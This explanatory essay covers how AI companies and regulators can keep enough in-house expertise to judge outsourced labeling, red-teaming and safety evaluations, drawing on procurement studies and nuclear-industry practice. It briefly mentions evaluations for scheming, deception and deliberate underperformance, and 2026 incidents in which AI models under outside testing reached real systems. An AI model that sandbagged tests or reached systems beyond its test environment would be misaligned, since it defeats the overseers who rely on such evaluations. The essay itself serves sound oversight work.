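# In-house expertise for overseeing outsourced AI evaluations, red-teaming and data labeling

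## What is outsourced, and what the buyer must be able to do

In-house expertise for overseeing outsourced AI work is the knowledge and staff that an AI company or public body keeps so that it can commission, check and act on work done by outsiders. Frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable models, buy much of the human judgement that goes into those models. A lab first trains a model on a vast body of text, then refines it in post-training with worked examples, scored tasks and people's ratings of its answers. Before release, the lab tests what the model can do and how it behaves. Outside firms supply much of the post-training material and run some of the tests. Governments that want to know how dangerous a model is also rely on outside testers.

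The buyer gets back a file of ratings, a list of weaknesses or a report with a score, and often nobody on its staff watched the work. Poor work can be hard to spot, since a batch of ratings done carelessly has as many rows as one done carefully. A low score on a test of dangerous skills can mean that the model lacks the skill or that the tester did not try very hard. The buyer needs someone on its staff who knows enough to tell the difference.

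### Labels, attacks and measurements

For years, buying data meant paying people to label pictures and text. 硅星人Pro's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology press, reports that labs now want tasks, along with simulated workplaces where a model can practise them and verifiers that decide whether the model succeeded. The work of annotation vendors, the firms that supply people for this, is now closer to setting and marking exams.

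Mercor, a San Francisco company, is the most prominent of these companies. Its customers include Anthropic and OpenAI, according to *AI unicorn Mercor acquires Deeptune after founder Brendan Foody backed the startup* (Lazarus, 2026), and its experts write tasks and scoring rubrics, the criteria for deciding whether the model did the task properly. Lawyers, doctors, writers and researchers with doctorates also rate the models' answers, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), which summarizes reporting by the news site The Information. The lab then decides whether to train on what it has bought. If it does, the model learns to satisfy the rubric, including any errors in it.

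Outsourced training data can improve a model substantially. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* reports a case from Mercor's own guide, in which specialists prepared 1,928 tasks for post-training Qwen3.5-397B-A17B. The model's first-attempt success rate on a separate set of 480 tasks rose from 16.11% to 27.29%. A lab that sees such a figure in a sales document still has to check whether the gain carries over to the work it cares about.

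Red-teaming means searching for failures by acting like an attacker or hostile user. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes an example. Before releasing ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, OpenAI invited a panel of subject-matter experts to try their own biological scenarios from start to finish on a "helpful-only" model, a version that answers even harmful requests. The experts scored how much the model would help someone like themselves compared with a novice, and commented on where its help was specific and where it only summarised. OpenAI used the results in its overall assessment for deploying the two systems.

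OpenAI calls this expert probing and reserves "red teaming" for stress tests of particular safeguards. The British government's AI Security Institute uses the term more broadly in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024), for domain experts who probe a model's capabilities as well as its safeguards. Some of these experts work through the set steps of a scenario, such as a particular crime. Others start from an open goal like "make a lot of money" and see how far the model gets. By that definition, the biology panel was a red team. A buyer whose contract asks only for "a red team" may therefore get a test of the safeguards when it wanted to know what the model can do without them.

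An evaluation measures a capability or a tendency, usually on a fixed set of tasks. For GPT-5, OpenAI arranged outside evaluations of long autonomous work, scheming, deception, laboratory experiment planning and offensive hacking. METR, a research organisation, supplied its "time horizon" measure, which rates a model by the length of task it can complete. SecureBio, a biosecurity group, supplied a test of virology skills. OpenAI gave testers early versions of the model, some with fewer safeguards. Several organisations could also read the model's reasoning to catch deliberate underperformance. Each outside team delivered a claim or an assessment about a particular capability. OpenAI considers such findings when it decides on release, and publishes summaries in the system card, the document that accompanies a new model.

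Sometimes the buyer does the difficult work itself and pays outsiders to check it. When OpenAI prepared gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and alter, it retrained the model adversarially to estimate how dangerous a malicious user could make it. OpenAI said that few organisations outside the major labs have the infrastructure and skill to do this, so it showed external assessors its methods and results over several weeks and asked for recommendations. It then changed its procedure, recorded which recommendations it had adopted and explained why it had refused the others. A company needs its own specialists to give sound reasons for refusing a specialist's recommendation.

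### Sellers and sums

Most of the available figures concern data, and Mercor's are the most detailed. *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation to take AI agent evaluation* (Riley, 2026) reports that the November 2026 funding round doubled the company's October 2025 valuation. Mercor's annualised revenue, which is one month's revenue multiplied by twelve, passed $2 billion in June. Its actual revenue for the first half of 2026 was reportedly $614 million, up 70% on a year earlier. About 91% of that came from companies that build foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other products are built. Mercor pays roughly two thirds of its revenue to the contractors who do the work.

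Its main rivals are Scale AI, Surge AI and Handshake AI. Scale's valuation exceeded $29 billion when Meta invested in it in 2025, according to 硅星人Pro. Chinese suppliers are about half a year behind. One of them, UniPat, less than a year old, was reportedly negotiating a valuation of $2.5 billion in September 2026. The six largest Chinese labs spend about $500 million a year with American labeling firms, according to a Forbes estimate cited by EconoTimes. The estimate is uncertain because Forbes got it from two entrepreneurs who had heard it from executives at Tencent and ByteDance.

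Some buyers have started to check data more carefully because it is expensive. One record of a user's behaviour in an application can cost 1,000 to 3,000 yuan, so ten thousand records can cost 10 to 30 million yuan. 硅星人Pro reports that model companies now calculate the return on such purchases and run ablations, training with and without a dataset to see what it adds. They have blacklisted vendors whose data turned out to be messy.

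Data vendors also sell tests. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody (2026), presents it as an advantage that the company's work for labs and for ordinary businesses draws on the same network of more than five million experts, the same evaluation methods and the same post-training infrastructure. A customer may therefore buy both the training tasks and the measurement of their effect from one firm, and it needs an independent way to measure whether the tasks worked. The relationship is more complicated when the customer also invests in the vendor. *Nvidia Discusses Funding Its AI Data Supplier Mercor*, in The Information, reported that Nvidia uses Mercor's labeling to develop its open models. Nvidia then joined Mercor's November funding round.

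Prices for red-teaming and evaluations are harder to find. OpenAI offers to pay all its third-party assessors, in fees or in credit for using its models, and some decline. It does not disclose the amounts.

### Who may direct the work

When a company buys data, the risk is that it supervises the vendor too little. It may direct the work as closely as it likes, whether by rewriting the instructions, sending back a batch or changing vendors, because nobody outside the deal relies on the vendor's independence.

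A company that pays for outside tests must still choose which areas of risk to test, decide how much access testers get, and make sure they have the right version of the model. But it also wants the testers' findings to count as independent confirmation, which limits how far it can direct their work. For example, OpenAI describes independent evaluations as open-ended testing in which outside teams apply their own methods, and it states that no payment depends on the results. Under the contract excerpts it has published, however, work that a tester produces with an unreleased model is OpenAI's confidential information, and the tester needs written approval before publishing. OpenAI says it reviews the work for confidentiality and factual accuracy. Those reasons are reasonable, but a reader of the finished report cannot tell whether the review changed anything of substance.

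A company has a different role when it gives access to a tester it does not direct. The AI Security Institute tests models before release with the developers' cooperation, and it says its legitimacy comes partly from its freedom to choose which risks to examine. If the developer chose the questions or the pass mark, the result would only add to the developer's own evidence. The developer knows the model best, so it can usefully point out that a tool was broken or that the testers used the wrong settings. But it should not be the judge of whether the testing was good enough, because it gains from a mild result. That is a job for the testers' own quality control and the officials who act on the findings. Developers can still influence such testers by withholding the model. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar?* (2024), which draws on interviews with 16 experts from companies, universities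 and civil society, found that companies had discretion over evaluations and that testers without an existing relationship had limited access.

A regulator may commission tests itself and supervise the contractor, or it may rely on tests that the AI company paid for. In the second case it has no contract with the tester, gives no instructions and can only judge the results it receives. The European Union's AI Act allows both approaches. It requires developers of general-purpose models to evaluate them for "systemic risks" and gives the EU's AI Office a mandate to evaluate models. The Ada Lovelace Institute objected in 2024 that the policy proposals of the time let companies choose which evaluations to conduct. A company's file could be misleading even if every test in it were sound, and officials will notice only if they know what else a tester could have measured.

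In older fields, an accreditation body does part of this judging, but AI testing has no such body yet. Shea Brown, who runs the assurance firm BABL AI, told fathomai in *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* that clients "can't really tell who's legitimate and who can actually do the work." Brown sells such work and would probably gain from accreditation, and these clients are mainly companies that use AI rather than build it. A frontier lab is better placed than they are to judge a tester, though a regulator with a small technical staff may not be.

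### The intelligent customer

The nuclear industry has had to work out what a buyer must be able to do when its contractors know more than it does. The company that holds the licence for a British nuclear site remains responsible for safety whoever does the work. Inspectors at the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) use its *Licensee Core Safety and Intelligent Customer Capabilities* (2024) to help assess whether the company is fit to buy that work. ONR defines an "intelligent customer" as an organisation that can understand where and when it needs work done, specify that work, understand and set suitable standards for it, supervise and control it, and review, evaluate and accept the result. The International Atomic Energy Agency's shorter definition covers only specifying the work and assessing the result. ONR's version adds judging where and when work is needed and supervising it while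 it is done. The 2026 incidents in which AI models being tested by outside parties reached real systems suggest that such supervision is worthwhile.

The five abilities also apply to AI with little change. They become questions that OpenAI's own staff would have to answer about its biology panel.

| Ability | Questions about the biology panel |
|---|---|
| See the need | What can a panel find out that automated tests cannot? Is this model enough of an advance to justify the experts' time? |
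| Specify the work | Should the experts play a novice or a trained biologist? Do they get the model with its safeguards or without? |
| Set standards | How much help is too much, compared with what the same novice could do with a search engine? Did anyone fix that line before the scores came in? |
| Supervise | Are the experts using the right version of the model, and keeping a transcript, the full record of what it wrote and did? |
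| Evaluate and accept | Do the scores fit the transcripts? Would a second panel agree? If the scores are low, is the model weak or did the experts give up early? |

The AI Security Institute advises against drawing strong claims from automated tests alone, but full expert red-teaming can take several weeks, so the buyer has to weigh whether to order it. The Institute wants prompts to resemble what the person in the risk scenario would write, and to be copied from recorded sessions with such people if possible, because an expert asks for things a novice would not think of. It also observes that red-teamers usually try each scenario only once, so the question about a second panel matters.

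The nuclear model fits least well for setting standards. A nuclear operator can often start from a published standard. Rumman Chowdhury, whose company Humane Intelligence builds and runs evaluations, told fathomai that in every engagement the client and the evaluator have to work out together what "good" means. An AI buyer that has no view of its own about what "good" means will end up adopting the seller's view.

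ONR does not require the customer to know enough to carry out the detailed analysis itself. In its example, contractors may write a safety case, the documented argument that a plant is safe, but the licensee must be able to confirm that the contractors are qualified, that their method is appropriate and that they used the right data and assumptions. The licensee must also understand the limitations of the analysis, challenge the work, and lead the presentation of the argument to the regulator.

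By the same measure, someone at OpenAI must be able to notice when a scenario skips the laboratory step at which most novices would fail, and to defend the panel's conclusion to a regulator without calling in the panel, but nobody there needs to be able to culture a virus. ONR expects several people to hold this capability collectively. It sets no fixed depth of knowledge and leaves the licensee to judge how much each function needs. Making that judgement already requires some knowledge of the field, a circularity that management researchers study as absorptive capacity.

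## Why judging bought expertise takes expertise of one's own

*Absorptive Capacity* (Cohen and Levinthal, 1990) is the standard account of this circularity. It defines absorptive capacity as a firm's ability to recognise the value of outside information, assimilate it and apply it to commercial ends, and argues that this ability depends largely on what the firm already knows. An AI company's staff might not see that a tester's finding matters, might misunderstand it, or might understand it but not know what to change in the model.

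### How prior knowledge works

Individuals learn by linking new ideas to ones they already have. Cohen and Levinthal cite an experiment in which students who knew the programming language Pascal learned LISP much more effectively than students who started with LISP, partly because they better understood what the programming concepts meant. They add that learners who stop practising before they have mastered one kind of problem carry little over to the next, so brief exposure does little. By that reasoning, a contracts manager who takes a two-day course in AI testing will learn the vocabulary but won't gain much judgement.

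An organisation's capacity is more than the sum of its employees' capacities, because what one person learns has to reach the people who can use it. A company might appoint one expert to read every outside report and explain it to everyone else. Cohen and Levinthal call this person a gatekeeper and warn that the arrangement fails if colleagues know too little to follow the explanation. In a field that changes quickly and unpredictably, they would rather have many employees in touch with outside sources, since nobody can predict who will need a given piece of information. These employees need enough shared knowledge to talk to one another, but if they all know the same things, they may start to dismiss ideas from elsewhere.

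Cohen and Levinthal think a company can buy this capacity only up to a point by hiring consultants or new staff, because much of the necessary knowledge concerns the firm itself, such as its routines, its needs and the things nobody has written down. A consultant can tell an AI company whether a tester's statistics are sound, but may not know that the product team plans to give the model a web browser, which the tester did not include in the tests.

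The problem gets worse over time. A firm that already knows something about a field can learn more about it easily and can read early signs of where it is going. A firm that stops investing in that knowledge loses both advantages. It misses the signs, so it sees no reason to invest, and if it does notice later, catching up is harder than keeping up would have been. Cohen and Levinthal call this "lockout". Suppose a lab lets its only biosecurity specialists go and relies on a vendor's yearly test. A year later, models become able to diagnose a failed laboratory experiment from a photograph. The remaining staff read about this but don't have the expertise to recognise the risk. They think of it as a feature for students, so nobody asks the vendor to test it.

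Cohen and Levinthal tested part of this theory on data about research spending. If companies do research partly to learn from others, they should spend more where learning is harder. The researchers combined data on 1,719 business units of 318 American manufacturers from 1975 to 1977 with a survey in which research managers rated how much various sciences mattered to their industry. They assumed that basic science is harder to absorb than applied science because its results are less tailored to any one firm. Research spending as a share of sales rose with the relevance of basic science but not with that of applied science. The coefficients were 0.189 and −0.080 in one version of the analysis, and the difference was statistically significant in every version. Computer science was an exception, since they had classed it as applied but its effect resembled that of some basic sciences. They suggested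 that its rapid progress made it harder to follow.

This evidence is indirect, because it shows companies spending as if absorptive capacity mattered to them but does not show any of them judging a supplier's work. Some of Cohen and Levinthal's reasoning even suggests that buyers need less expertise. They treat knowledge from suppliers and contract laboratories as relatively easy to absorb because it is tailored to the customer, so on their model a company needs less research of its own to use a commissioned report than to use a university's findings. But the seller of a commissioned report has an interest in making it look good. A footnote in their article says that markets for information often fail because the buyer cannot value what is on offer and the seller takes advantage. A buyer therefore needs some knowledge to use honest work and additional knowledge to catch bad work, and the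 theory of absorptive capacity is mostly about using honest work.

### Knowing more than one makes

Brusoni, Prencipe and Pavitt (2001) asked why firms keep knowledge about things they no longer make. They studied aircraft engine makers, which bought control systems from specialised suppliers but kept engineers who understood them, and gave two reasons for this. The technologies in an engine improve at different speeds, and a change in one part can upset another in ways that neither part's supplier can foresee. Someone at the engine maker has to notice when a better control system requires changes elsewhere in the engine. An AI company is in much the same position when it buys coding tasks. The vendor knows its tasks, but only the company can find out whether training on them has made the model worse at admitting mistakes.

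No company can make everything. Rothaermel and Alexandre (2009), in *Ambidexterity in Technology Sourcing*, note that even IBM, long a world leader in patents, received only 1.72% of the American patents granted in 2007. They surveyed a random sample of American manufacturers and combined the answers with public records. Firms that mixed internal and external sources of technology performed better than firms near either extreme, and those with more absorptive capacity gained more from the mix. Grimpe and Kaiser (2010) found a similar pattern for outsourced research among German firms, again with larger gains for those that did research of their own. Mayer and Salomon (2006) studied contracts for information technology services and found that firms with strong technical skills could outsource even some risky work because they could manage the contracts. In all three studies, in-house skill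 goes together with successful buying, but it is less clear that the skill causes the success, since well-run firms may be better at both.

Weigelt (2009), in *The impact of outsourcing new technologies on integrative capabilities and performance*, points out that a bank that outsources a new technology gets access to it but still has to fit it into its existing processes and use it effectively in the market. Likewise, a lab can buy a thousand expert-written medical questions and still have nobody who can tell which of the model's wrong answers would hurt a patient.

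Some evidence points the other way. *Overcoming the false dichotomy between internal R&D and external knowledge acquisition*, by Denicolai, Ramirez and Tidd, followed 325 listed European companies from 2008 to 2012. It found that firms absorbed and exploited bought knowledge faster than knowledge they had generated themselves, though internal knowledge brought higher returns over the longer term. The paper suggests that bought knowledge may be better documented and closer to finished because someone has already prepared it for sale. The study counted only codified assets in company accounts, such as patents, licences and software, so the result applies better to a packaged test suite than to a red team's judgement. A lab with a deadline may reasonably buy the suite and learn how it works afterwards.

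Buyers also withhold information that suppliers need. Martinez-Noya, Garcia-Canal and Guillen (2013), in *R&D Outsourcing and the Effectiveness of Intangible Investments*, surveyed 170 technology-intensive firms in Europe and the United States. Suppliers often put effort into learning a client's procedures, and the client normally benefits. The benefit shrank as the work required more of the client's core knowledge, which the researchers attributed to clients guarding against leaks, but it did not shrink when the supplier was a non-profit research centre. An AI company might therefore tell a non-profit evaluator such as METR things that it would keep from Mercor, which also works for its rivals. If the company won't explain its training methods to any outsider, its own staff will have to connect the outsider's results to those methods.

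Most studies in this literature measure innovation or profit, and few examine who inside a firm should know what. According to *Absorbing the Concept of Absorptive Capacity*, a review written twenty years after Cohen and Levinthal's article, researchers had concentrated on tangible outcomes and relatively neglected individuals and the design of organisations. Even a manager who accepts the theory cannot use it to work out how many virologists to employ.

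### Incomplete contracts and quality that buyers cannot see

A buyer with no expertise can rarely count on the contract to cover everything. Nearly all contracts for complicated work are what economists call incomplete, meaning that they do not settle what happens in every situation that could arise. Nobody can foresee every situation, and writing down even the foreseeable ones is expensive.

*State Capacity and Infrastructure Costs* (Liscow, Slattery and Nober, 2025) lists examples from road building of "change orders", the amendments that an agency and its contractor negotiate once work has begun. In one, a contractor digging for a structure struck unexpected rock, which added $12,000. In another, the specified material did not work well, and redoing the job with a different one cost $404,250. Contractors know such changes happen. One state official surveyed for *Procurement and Infrastructure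 Costs* (Liscow, Nober and Slattery, 2024) explained that bidders treat unclear specifications as a risk and raise their prices to cover it. An agency with a vague plan therefore pays more from the start, and may pay more again if it has to renegotiate.

Gaps in an AI contract are hard to see. Suppose the instructions tell annotators to prefer the more helpful of two answers. One answer is thorough but contains a small error, and the other is correct but too short to be very useful. If the buyer has no one following the work, a team leader at the annotation vendor will decide which is better, perhaps differently from one day to the next, and the model will learn from both decisions. The vendor hasn't broken the contract, so the buyer has no grounds for complaint.

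Buyers also cannot judge the quality of some goods even after using them. Economists call these credence goods. Medical treatment is the usual example, because a patient who feels better after an operation does not know whether it was necessary. Many bought evaluations have a similar problem. If an evaluator reports that a model gives little help with building a weapon, and no one builds a weapon with it, the company still cannot tell whether the report was right or the company was lucky.

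How well a buyer can judge outsourced work depends partly on the buyer's own expertise. A surgeon can often tell from another surgeon's notes whether an operation made sense, even though the patient cannot. Similarly, someone who knows how to get the best out of a model can read test transcripts and notice that the model kept failing because a tool was broken. But even an expert cannot judge the work fully from transcripts, because they do not include the attacks that the testers never thought of.

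### What competent buyers save

The best measurements of the value of a skilled buyer come from government purchasing. Decarolis, Giuffrida and colleagues (2020), in *Bureaucratic Competence and Procurement Outcomes*, studied contracts for services and public works awarded by 96 US federal bureaus between 2010 and 2015. They measured competence using a yearly survey in which federal employees rate the overall quality of their own unit's work, and performance using delays, cost overruns and the number of times a contract was open to renegotiation.

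NASA and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had the highest competence ratings, yet their contracts ran later and further over budget than those of the two lowest-rated agencies, the Department of Veterans Affairs and the Department of Justice. This is probably because NASA buys more complicated things. Since a simple comparison of agencies would therefore be misleading, the researchers looked at what happened when relatively young, well-paid managers and other white-collar staff died. Such deaths disrupt an office for reasons unrelated to its contracts, and a well-run office copes better because it depends less on any one person.

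With this method, they estimated that raising competence by one standard deviation, a measure of the typical spread between bureaus, cut days of delay by 23% and cost overruns by 29%, and roughly halved the number of renegotiations. If every bureau had been as competent as NASA's Glenn Research Center, which ranked at about the 90th percentile, overruns would have been $14.7 billion lower over the period. The estimate assumes that a colleague's death affects contracts only through the office's competence, and it relies on employees' opinions of their own work. Competence here also includes skills, incentives and cooperation among staff. The researchers tried to separate the three and found suggestive evidence that cooperation mattered most. They concluded that certifying individual contracting officers is useful but may not be enough. Similarly, an AI company could hire an excellent evaluation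 scientist and benefit little if its legal team writes the testing contract without consulting that person.

Liscow and colleagues looked more closely at individual buyers by matching about 1,700 California transport department projects to personnel data on the engineers who ran them. They estimated an engineer's quality from pay beyond what job title and year would predict, a rough measure that does rise with experience. Replacing a project head at the 25th percentile of quality with one at the 75th was associated with 14% lower costs, or $384,000 on the median project.

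Their comparison of project heads and construction heads is more useful for AI buyers than the headline figure. A project head oversees everything from the first plans onwards, while a construction head manages the contractor once building starts. Better construction heads reduced cost overruns, but that lowered total costs by only 0.8%, and the authors found no relationship between construction heads' quality alone and total costs. By the time construction heads take over, someone else has drawn up the plans and chosen the contractor. Similarly, if a company brings in its experts only to check the delivered work, most of the avoidable mistakes may already be in the specification.

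Losing experienced people is expensive too. When the share of engineers retiring in a California district was one percentage point higher, projects there cost 4.3% more on average and took about twelve more days of work. Liscow and colleagues calculated that if 1% of the state's engineers retired, projects would cost $80.2 million more, while the department would save $14.4 million in pay and benefits. The extra cost reflects both lost knowledge and heavier workloads for the remaining engineers, and the researchers could not fully separate the two effects.

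Their national figures are weaker grounds for paying for skilled staff than the California results. They compared 250 resurfacing projects, five from each state, with survey answers from 123 officials and 211 contractors, and only about 3% of the contractors they approached replied. Costs were higher in states whose respondents expected more change orders, and in states whose respondents worried more about what consultants cost. But they tested 79 survey answers, and few of the correlations survived a correction for running so many tests. *Why Is US Transportation Infrastructure So Expensive to Build?* (Liscow, 2026), a talk by one of the researchers, repeats the finding that one more highway employee per thousand residents goes with 26% lower costs. That estimate has a standard error of about 16 points, too large to rule out no effect.

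### What could replace in-house knowledge

People buy things they do not understand every day, and it usually goes well. A driver who knows nothing about brakes can rely on the garage's reputation, competition from the garage across the street, a mechanic's certificate, a guarantee on the parts, or a friend who looks at the brakes. Each of these has a counterpart in AI work.

Competition between suppliers has the best evidence. In the national road data, each additional bidder was associated with 8.3% lower costs, about $460,000 on an average project. In California, the quality of the project head mattered most where few of the potential bidders took part. This could be because competition protects a weak buyer or because, as Liscow and colleagues suggest, a good project head attracts bidders who would otherwise stay away. In the second case, competition is partly a result of the buyer's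 skill.

Competition works best when the offers differ only in price. Liscow and colleagues cite work by Allende and others on medicines in Chile, where one more bidder lowered costs by about 10%, and a study by Carril and others of American defence contracts, where wider advertising brought in more bidders and lower bids but also more delays and overruns. An AI company that wants clear recordings transcribed is like the Chilean medicine buyers. It can send three vendors the same hundred recordings, and a clerk with the correct transcripts can count the mistakes. If it asks three firms to red-team a model, it gets three lists of weaknesses, and the longest list may contain the least serious ones. To choose between the firms, the company needs someone who knows which weaknesses matter.

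Reputation can replace expertise when bad work is eventually discovered and other customers hear about it. This happens to some extent with data vendors, and a small start-up could avoid those that larger model companies have blacklisted. It would then be relying on those companies' expertise, which works as long as its needs resemble theirs and somebody keeps checking the vendors. Reputation works much less well for evaluators, because customers may never learn that a test missed a dangerous ability, and an evaluator could become well regarded for reports that are merely prompt, polite and reassuring.

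A warranty moves the cost of failure to the seller, who usually knows more about the risk. It works only if both sides can recognise a failure and the seller can afford to fix it. For example, an annotation vendor could promise to redo any batch in which fewer than 95% of the gold items (hidden tasks with known answers) are answered correctly. A buyer with no specialists could enforce that promise if someone competent and independent of the vendor wrote the gold items. But no evaluator could offer a meaningful warranty that a model will not help anyone make a biological weapon, because the harm would far exceed what the firm could pay. A promise to refund the fee if the model later proved dangerous would also give the evaluator a financial interest in how people interpreted later events.

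Certification suits skills that change slowly and that experts can examine in a standard way. It can confirm that a vendor stores confidential files securely or that an annotator is a licensed doctor, and few buyers would gain much by rechecking those things. It is less useful for judging whether a particular test fits a particular model. AI testing now lacks an accreditation body, but even if it had one, an accredited laboratory could flawlessly run a test that the buyer should never have ordered. The certifier also needs to keep up with the field, and the buyer would have to judge whether it does.

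The remaining substitute is a second outside opinion, which can be well worth the money. If two evaluators work separately, use different methods and reach the same conclusion, a buyer with little knowledge has reason to trust it more. The benefit shrinks if both use the same public test or depend on the company for future work, and it can disappear if the second reviewer knows less than the first. A road contractor told Liscow and colleagues that outside inspectors "just show up and ask you if everything is correct" and then copy down the contractor's own figures. The account is plausible, though contractors may have their own reasons to complain about inspectors. An AI company could make the same mistake by paying a consultancy to review an evaluation using only the evaluator's summary.

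Reviewers can also be too cautious. A state official in the same survey said that consultants design roads to be completely certain that nothing will fail, which makes them more expensive than necessary. An outside reviewer of AI tests has a similar incentive to recommend more than is needed, because the reviewer will be blamed for a missed danger but not for a needless delay. The buyer then has to decide which recommendations to refuse, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. When two outside experts disagree, the buyer can hire a third and go with the majority, but that settles the matter only if all three were answering the right question.

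So the substitutes are most useful where somebody has already established what good work looks like and how to recognise it. For routine labeling with checkable answers, a company can combine them and get by with very little subject knowledge. But when the work concerns a new kind of dangerous ability, the buyer still has to work out how to tell good work from bad, which is the hardest part.

### From roads to AI work

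The procurement studies measure cost, delay and renegotiation, but not whether the buyer accepted bad work, which is the main worry with a safety evaluation. They therefore give good support for having experts write the specification and manage the contract, and almost none for the claim that an in-house expert will spot a flawed result. That claim is plausible, but it rests on the reasoning about credence goods and absorptive capacity, and none of these studies has measured it.

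The direction of the effect probably carries over from road resurfacing to outsourced AI work. Liscow and colleagues chose resurfacing because it is simple and comparable across states, and they expect that buying more complicated projects is harder still. Decarolis and colleagues likewise argue that the buyer's role grows when the purchase is complex and not standardised. A red-teaming contract is less standardised than a resurfacing job, so the buyer has more to get wrong. But a lab should not expect a better evaluation manager to save it 14%, because that figure comes from a setting with decades of price records, and most prices for outsourced AI work are secret.

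Unlike a road agency, a frontier lab usually understands its subject, language models, better than its vendors do, and it learns more every day through its ordinary work. Cohen and Levinthal observed that absorptive capacity builds up as a by-product when a firm buys knowledge close to what it already does. When the subject is remote, the firm has to build the capacity deliberately and may not think to do so. Labs should therefore be good at judging coding tasks and worse at judging virology panels or legal rubrics, and the labs themselves will find these weaknesses hardest to see. A public regulator that builds no models is more like a road agency, with the added problem that its subject changes much faster than road building does.

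Expertise in testing AI models can go out of date quickly. A road engineer's twenty years of experience remain useful, but someone who last tested a model two years ago may not know what current models can do with the right tools. Cohen and Levinthal noted that firms that do their own research are better at using other people's. If that holds for AI testing, a company has a reason to keep running some of its own tests and writing some of its own tasks, even where outsiders could supply them all for less.

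## Deciding what to keep in-house, what to buy and from whom

Data labeling and red-teaming each consist of smaller activities, and some are much safer to outsource than others, so a company will usually decide better if it considers each activity separately.

### Sorting the activities

The buyer starts by listing the activities, including those that rarely appear in a contract, such as deciding what a test is for. It grades each one by the harm an unnoticed mistake would cause. Then it asks whether its own staff could detect the mistake in time from what the supplier delivers. It can then decide whether to do each activity itself, buy it, or do both.

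The grading follows nuclear practice, where ONR lets a licensee take a "graded approach" and supervise contractors more closely when their work matters more for safety. The question about detection resembles one in an Oxford memo, *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025). The memo suggests that when an evaluation's developer has interests that differ from the public's, officials should ask whether they would notice if the evaluation did not work, and how long it would take them to notice.

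When a hidden mistake would do little harm, the company can choose a vendor mainly on price and check the work occasionally. When a mistake would do serious harm but the staff could catch it, the company can still buy, as long as it pays for the checking. If the staff could not catch such a mistake, the company should do the work itself, have insiders and outsiders do it separately and compare the results, or wait to sign the contract until it has hired someone who can check the work. A company with little expertise may not know what its staff would miss, but it can plant mistakes in a finished batch and see whether the staff find them.

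The right choice varies even within one preference-labeling contract, in which annotators pick the better of two answers to the same prompt.

| Activity | Harm from a hidden mistake | Could the buyer detect it? | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding what "better" means | High, because every label repeats the mistake | Hardly, since careful annotators would follow the wrong rule | Make |
| Writing gold items | High, because a wrong answer key hides other mistakes | Only if a second person answers them without seeing the key | Make, with outside specialists where needed |
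| Comparing everyday answers | Low for one label, higher if many lean the same way | Yes, by relabeling a sample | Buy |
| Comparing answers about drug doses | High | Only with a doctor or pharmacist | Both: buy the labels, and have the company's own specialist relabel a sample |
| Deciding whether to train on the labels | High | Partly, by training with and without them | Make |

The work the company keeps is small compared with the thousands of comparisons it buys, so keeping it need not cost much. If the vendor also offers to write the labeling instructions, the company can follow the rule in ONR's *Procurement and Intelligent Customer Capability* (2024), a guide to buying security equipment and services for nuclear sites. Under that rule, contractors may write a specification, but the purchaser's own qualified staff should review it before the contract is placed.

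A biological-risk red team like OpenAI's panel is harder to buy well. If the outside experts give up early, they will underestimate the model, and the company may release it with weak safeguards because its staff might not notice the problem from the transcripts. The company should therefore hire outside experts for laboratory experience it cannot easily recruit, and have one or two biologists on its own staff run some of the same scenarios separately. If the staff biologists get much more help from the model, the outside experts' score is too low. Agreement between the two groups is weaker evidence that the score is right, since both may have missed the same thing. The company should also decide for itself how much help from the model would be enough to delay the release.

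In a cyber evaluation, the tester gives the model hacking tools and asks it to break into practice machines. A lab's engineers already understand most of this work, and success can be easy to confirm, for example when the model retrieves a secret file. The lab can therefore run routine tests itself throughout development and buy an outside test before release. Before an outside test starts, one of the buyer's own engineers should confirm that the practice machines are cut off from the internet. If they aren't, the model could damage somebody else's system before there is a report to check. The engineer should also have the power to stop the test, and a buyer with no such engineer is not ready to commission one.

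### What nuclear operators must keep

ONR uses the term "core safety capability" for the knowledge, experience and resources that a licensee must keep in-house to stay in control of safety. It covers technical, operational and managerial staff, including the people who act as intelligent customer and those in the "design authority", who understand why the plant's design is safe and maintain it. The nearest equivalent in an AI company would be the people who know how it trained a model and which safeguards the release depends on. Without them, a company with excellent contract managers could commission the right test and not know what a bad result meant.

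ONR regards direct employment as generally the most secure arrangement, but it also counts staff on loan from a parent company and selected "embedded contractors" as core. Embedded contractors go through the licensee's own induction and competence checks, work to its procedures, and need no more supervision than employees. They may also act as the intelligent customer. The licensee must justify the mix and ensure that staff on loan cannot return to the parent company without arrangements to replace them. The reactor's designer never counts as core, however long it stays involved.

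A Canadian version of these rules seems stricter. *The Intelligent Customer*, a paper by Jones from the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission, repeats much of the British text but allows only for staff on loan from a parent or partner company and does not mention embedded contractors.

Under the British rules, a lab could count a red-teamer on an agency contract as part of its core capability if it trains, manages and assesses that person as it does its employees, but it could not count an annotator who works in its office and takes instructions from the vendor. A manager who is unsure can ask what the lab's remaining staff would still know how to do if the vendor withdrew its people at short notice.

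ONR also expects a clear "make or buy" policy that considers how outsourcing affects safety in the short and long term. Cost may influence the choice but must not outweigh safety. Some established licensees have increased their use of contractors without ever having a coherent policy, and ONR asks them to justify the result. Many AI companies are probably in the same position because they have grown so quickly. The licensee's board owns the policy, and ONR calls the board the "ultimate" intelligent customer, so its members should have suitable training. An AI company's directors should be able to ask why the company buys a particular test and who on the staff could tell if it was bad, though they do not need to read transcripts themselves.

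The policy has to deal with dependence on a single specialist supplier. ONR expects a structured analysis of how scarce the supplier's skills are, how much site knowledge the job requires, and how easily the licensee could find a replacement. The licensee must justify the dependence and explain what it would do if the contract ended. Biological testing is an obvious place for an AI company to start, because few people are proficient at developing such tests, according to Thurnherr and colleagues. The company could keep a working copy of the supplier's test, pay a second group to learn it, or have one of its own biologists help run it each time. ONR applies the same analysis to the licensee's own staff when only one person can do a job.

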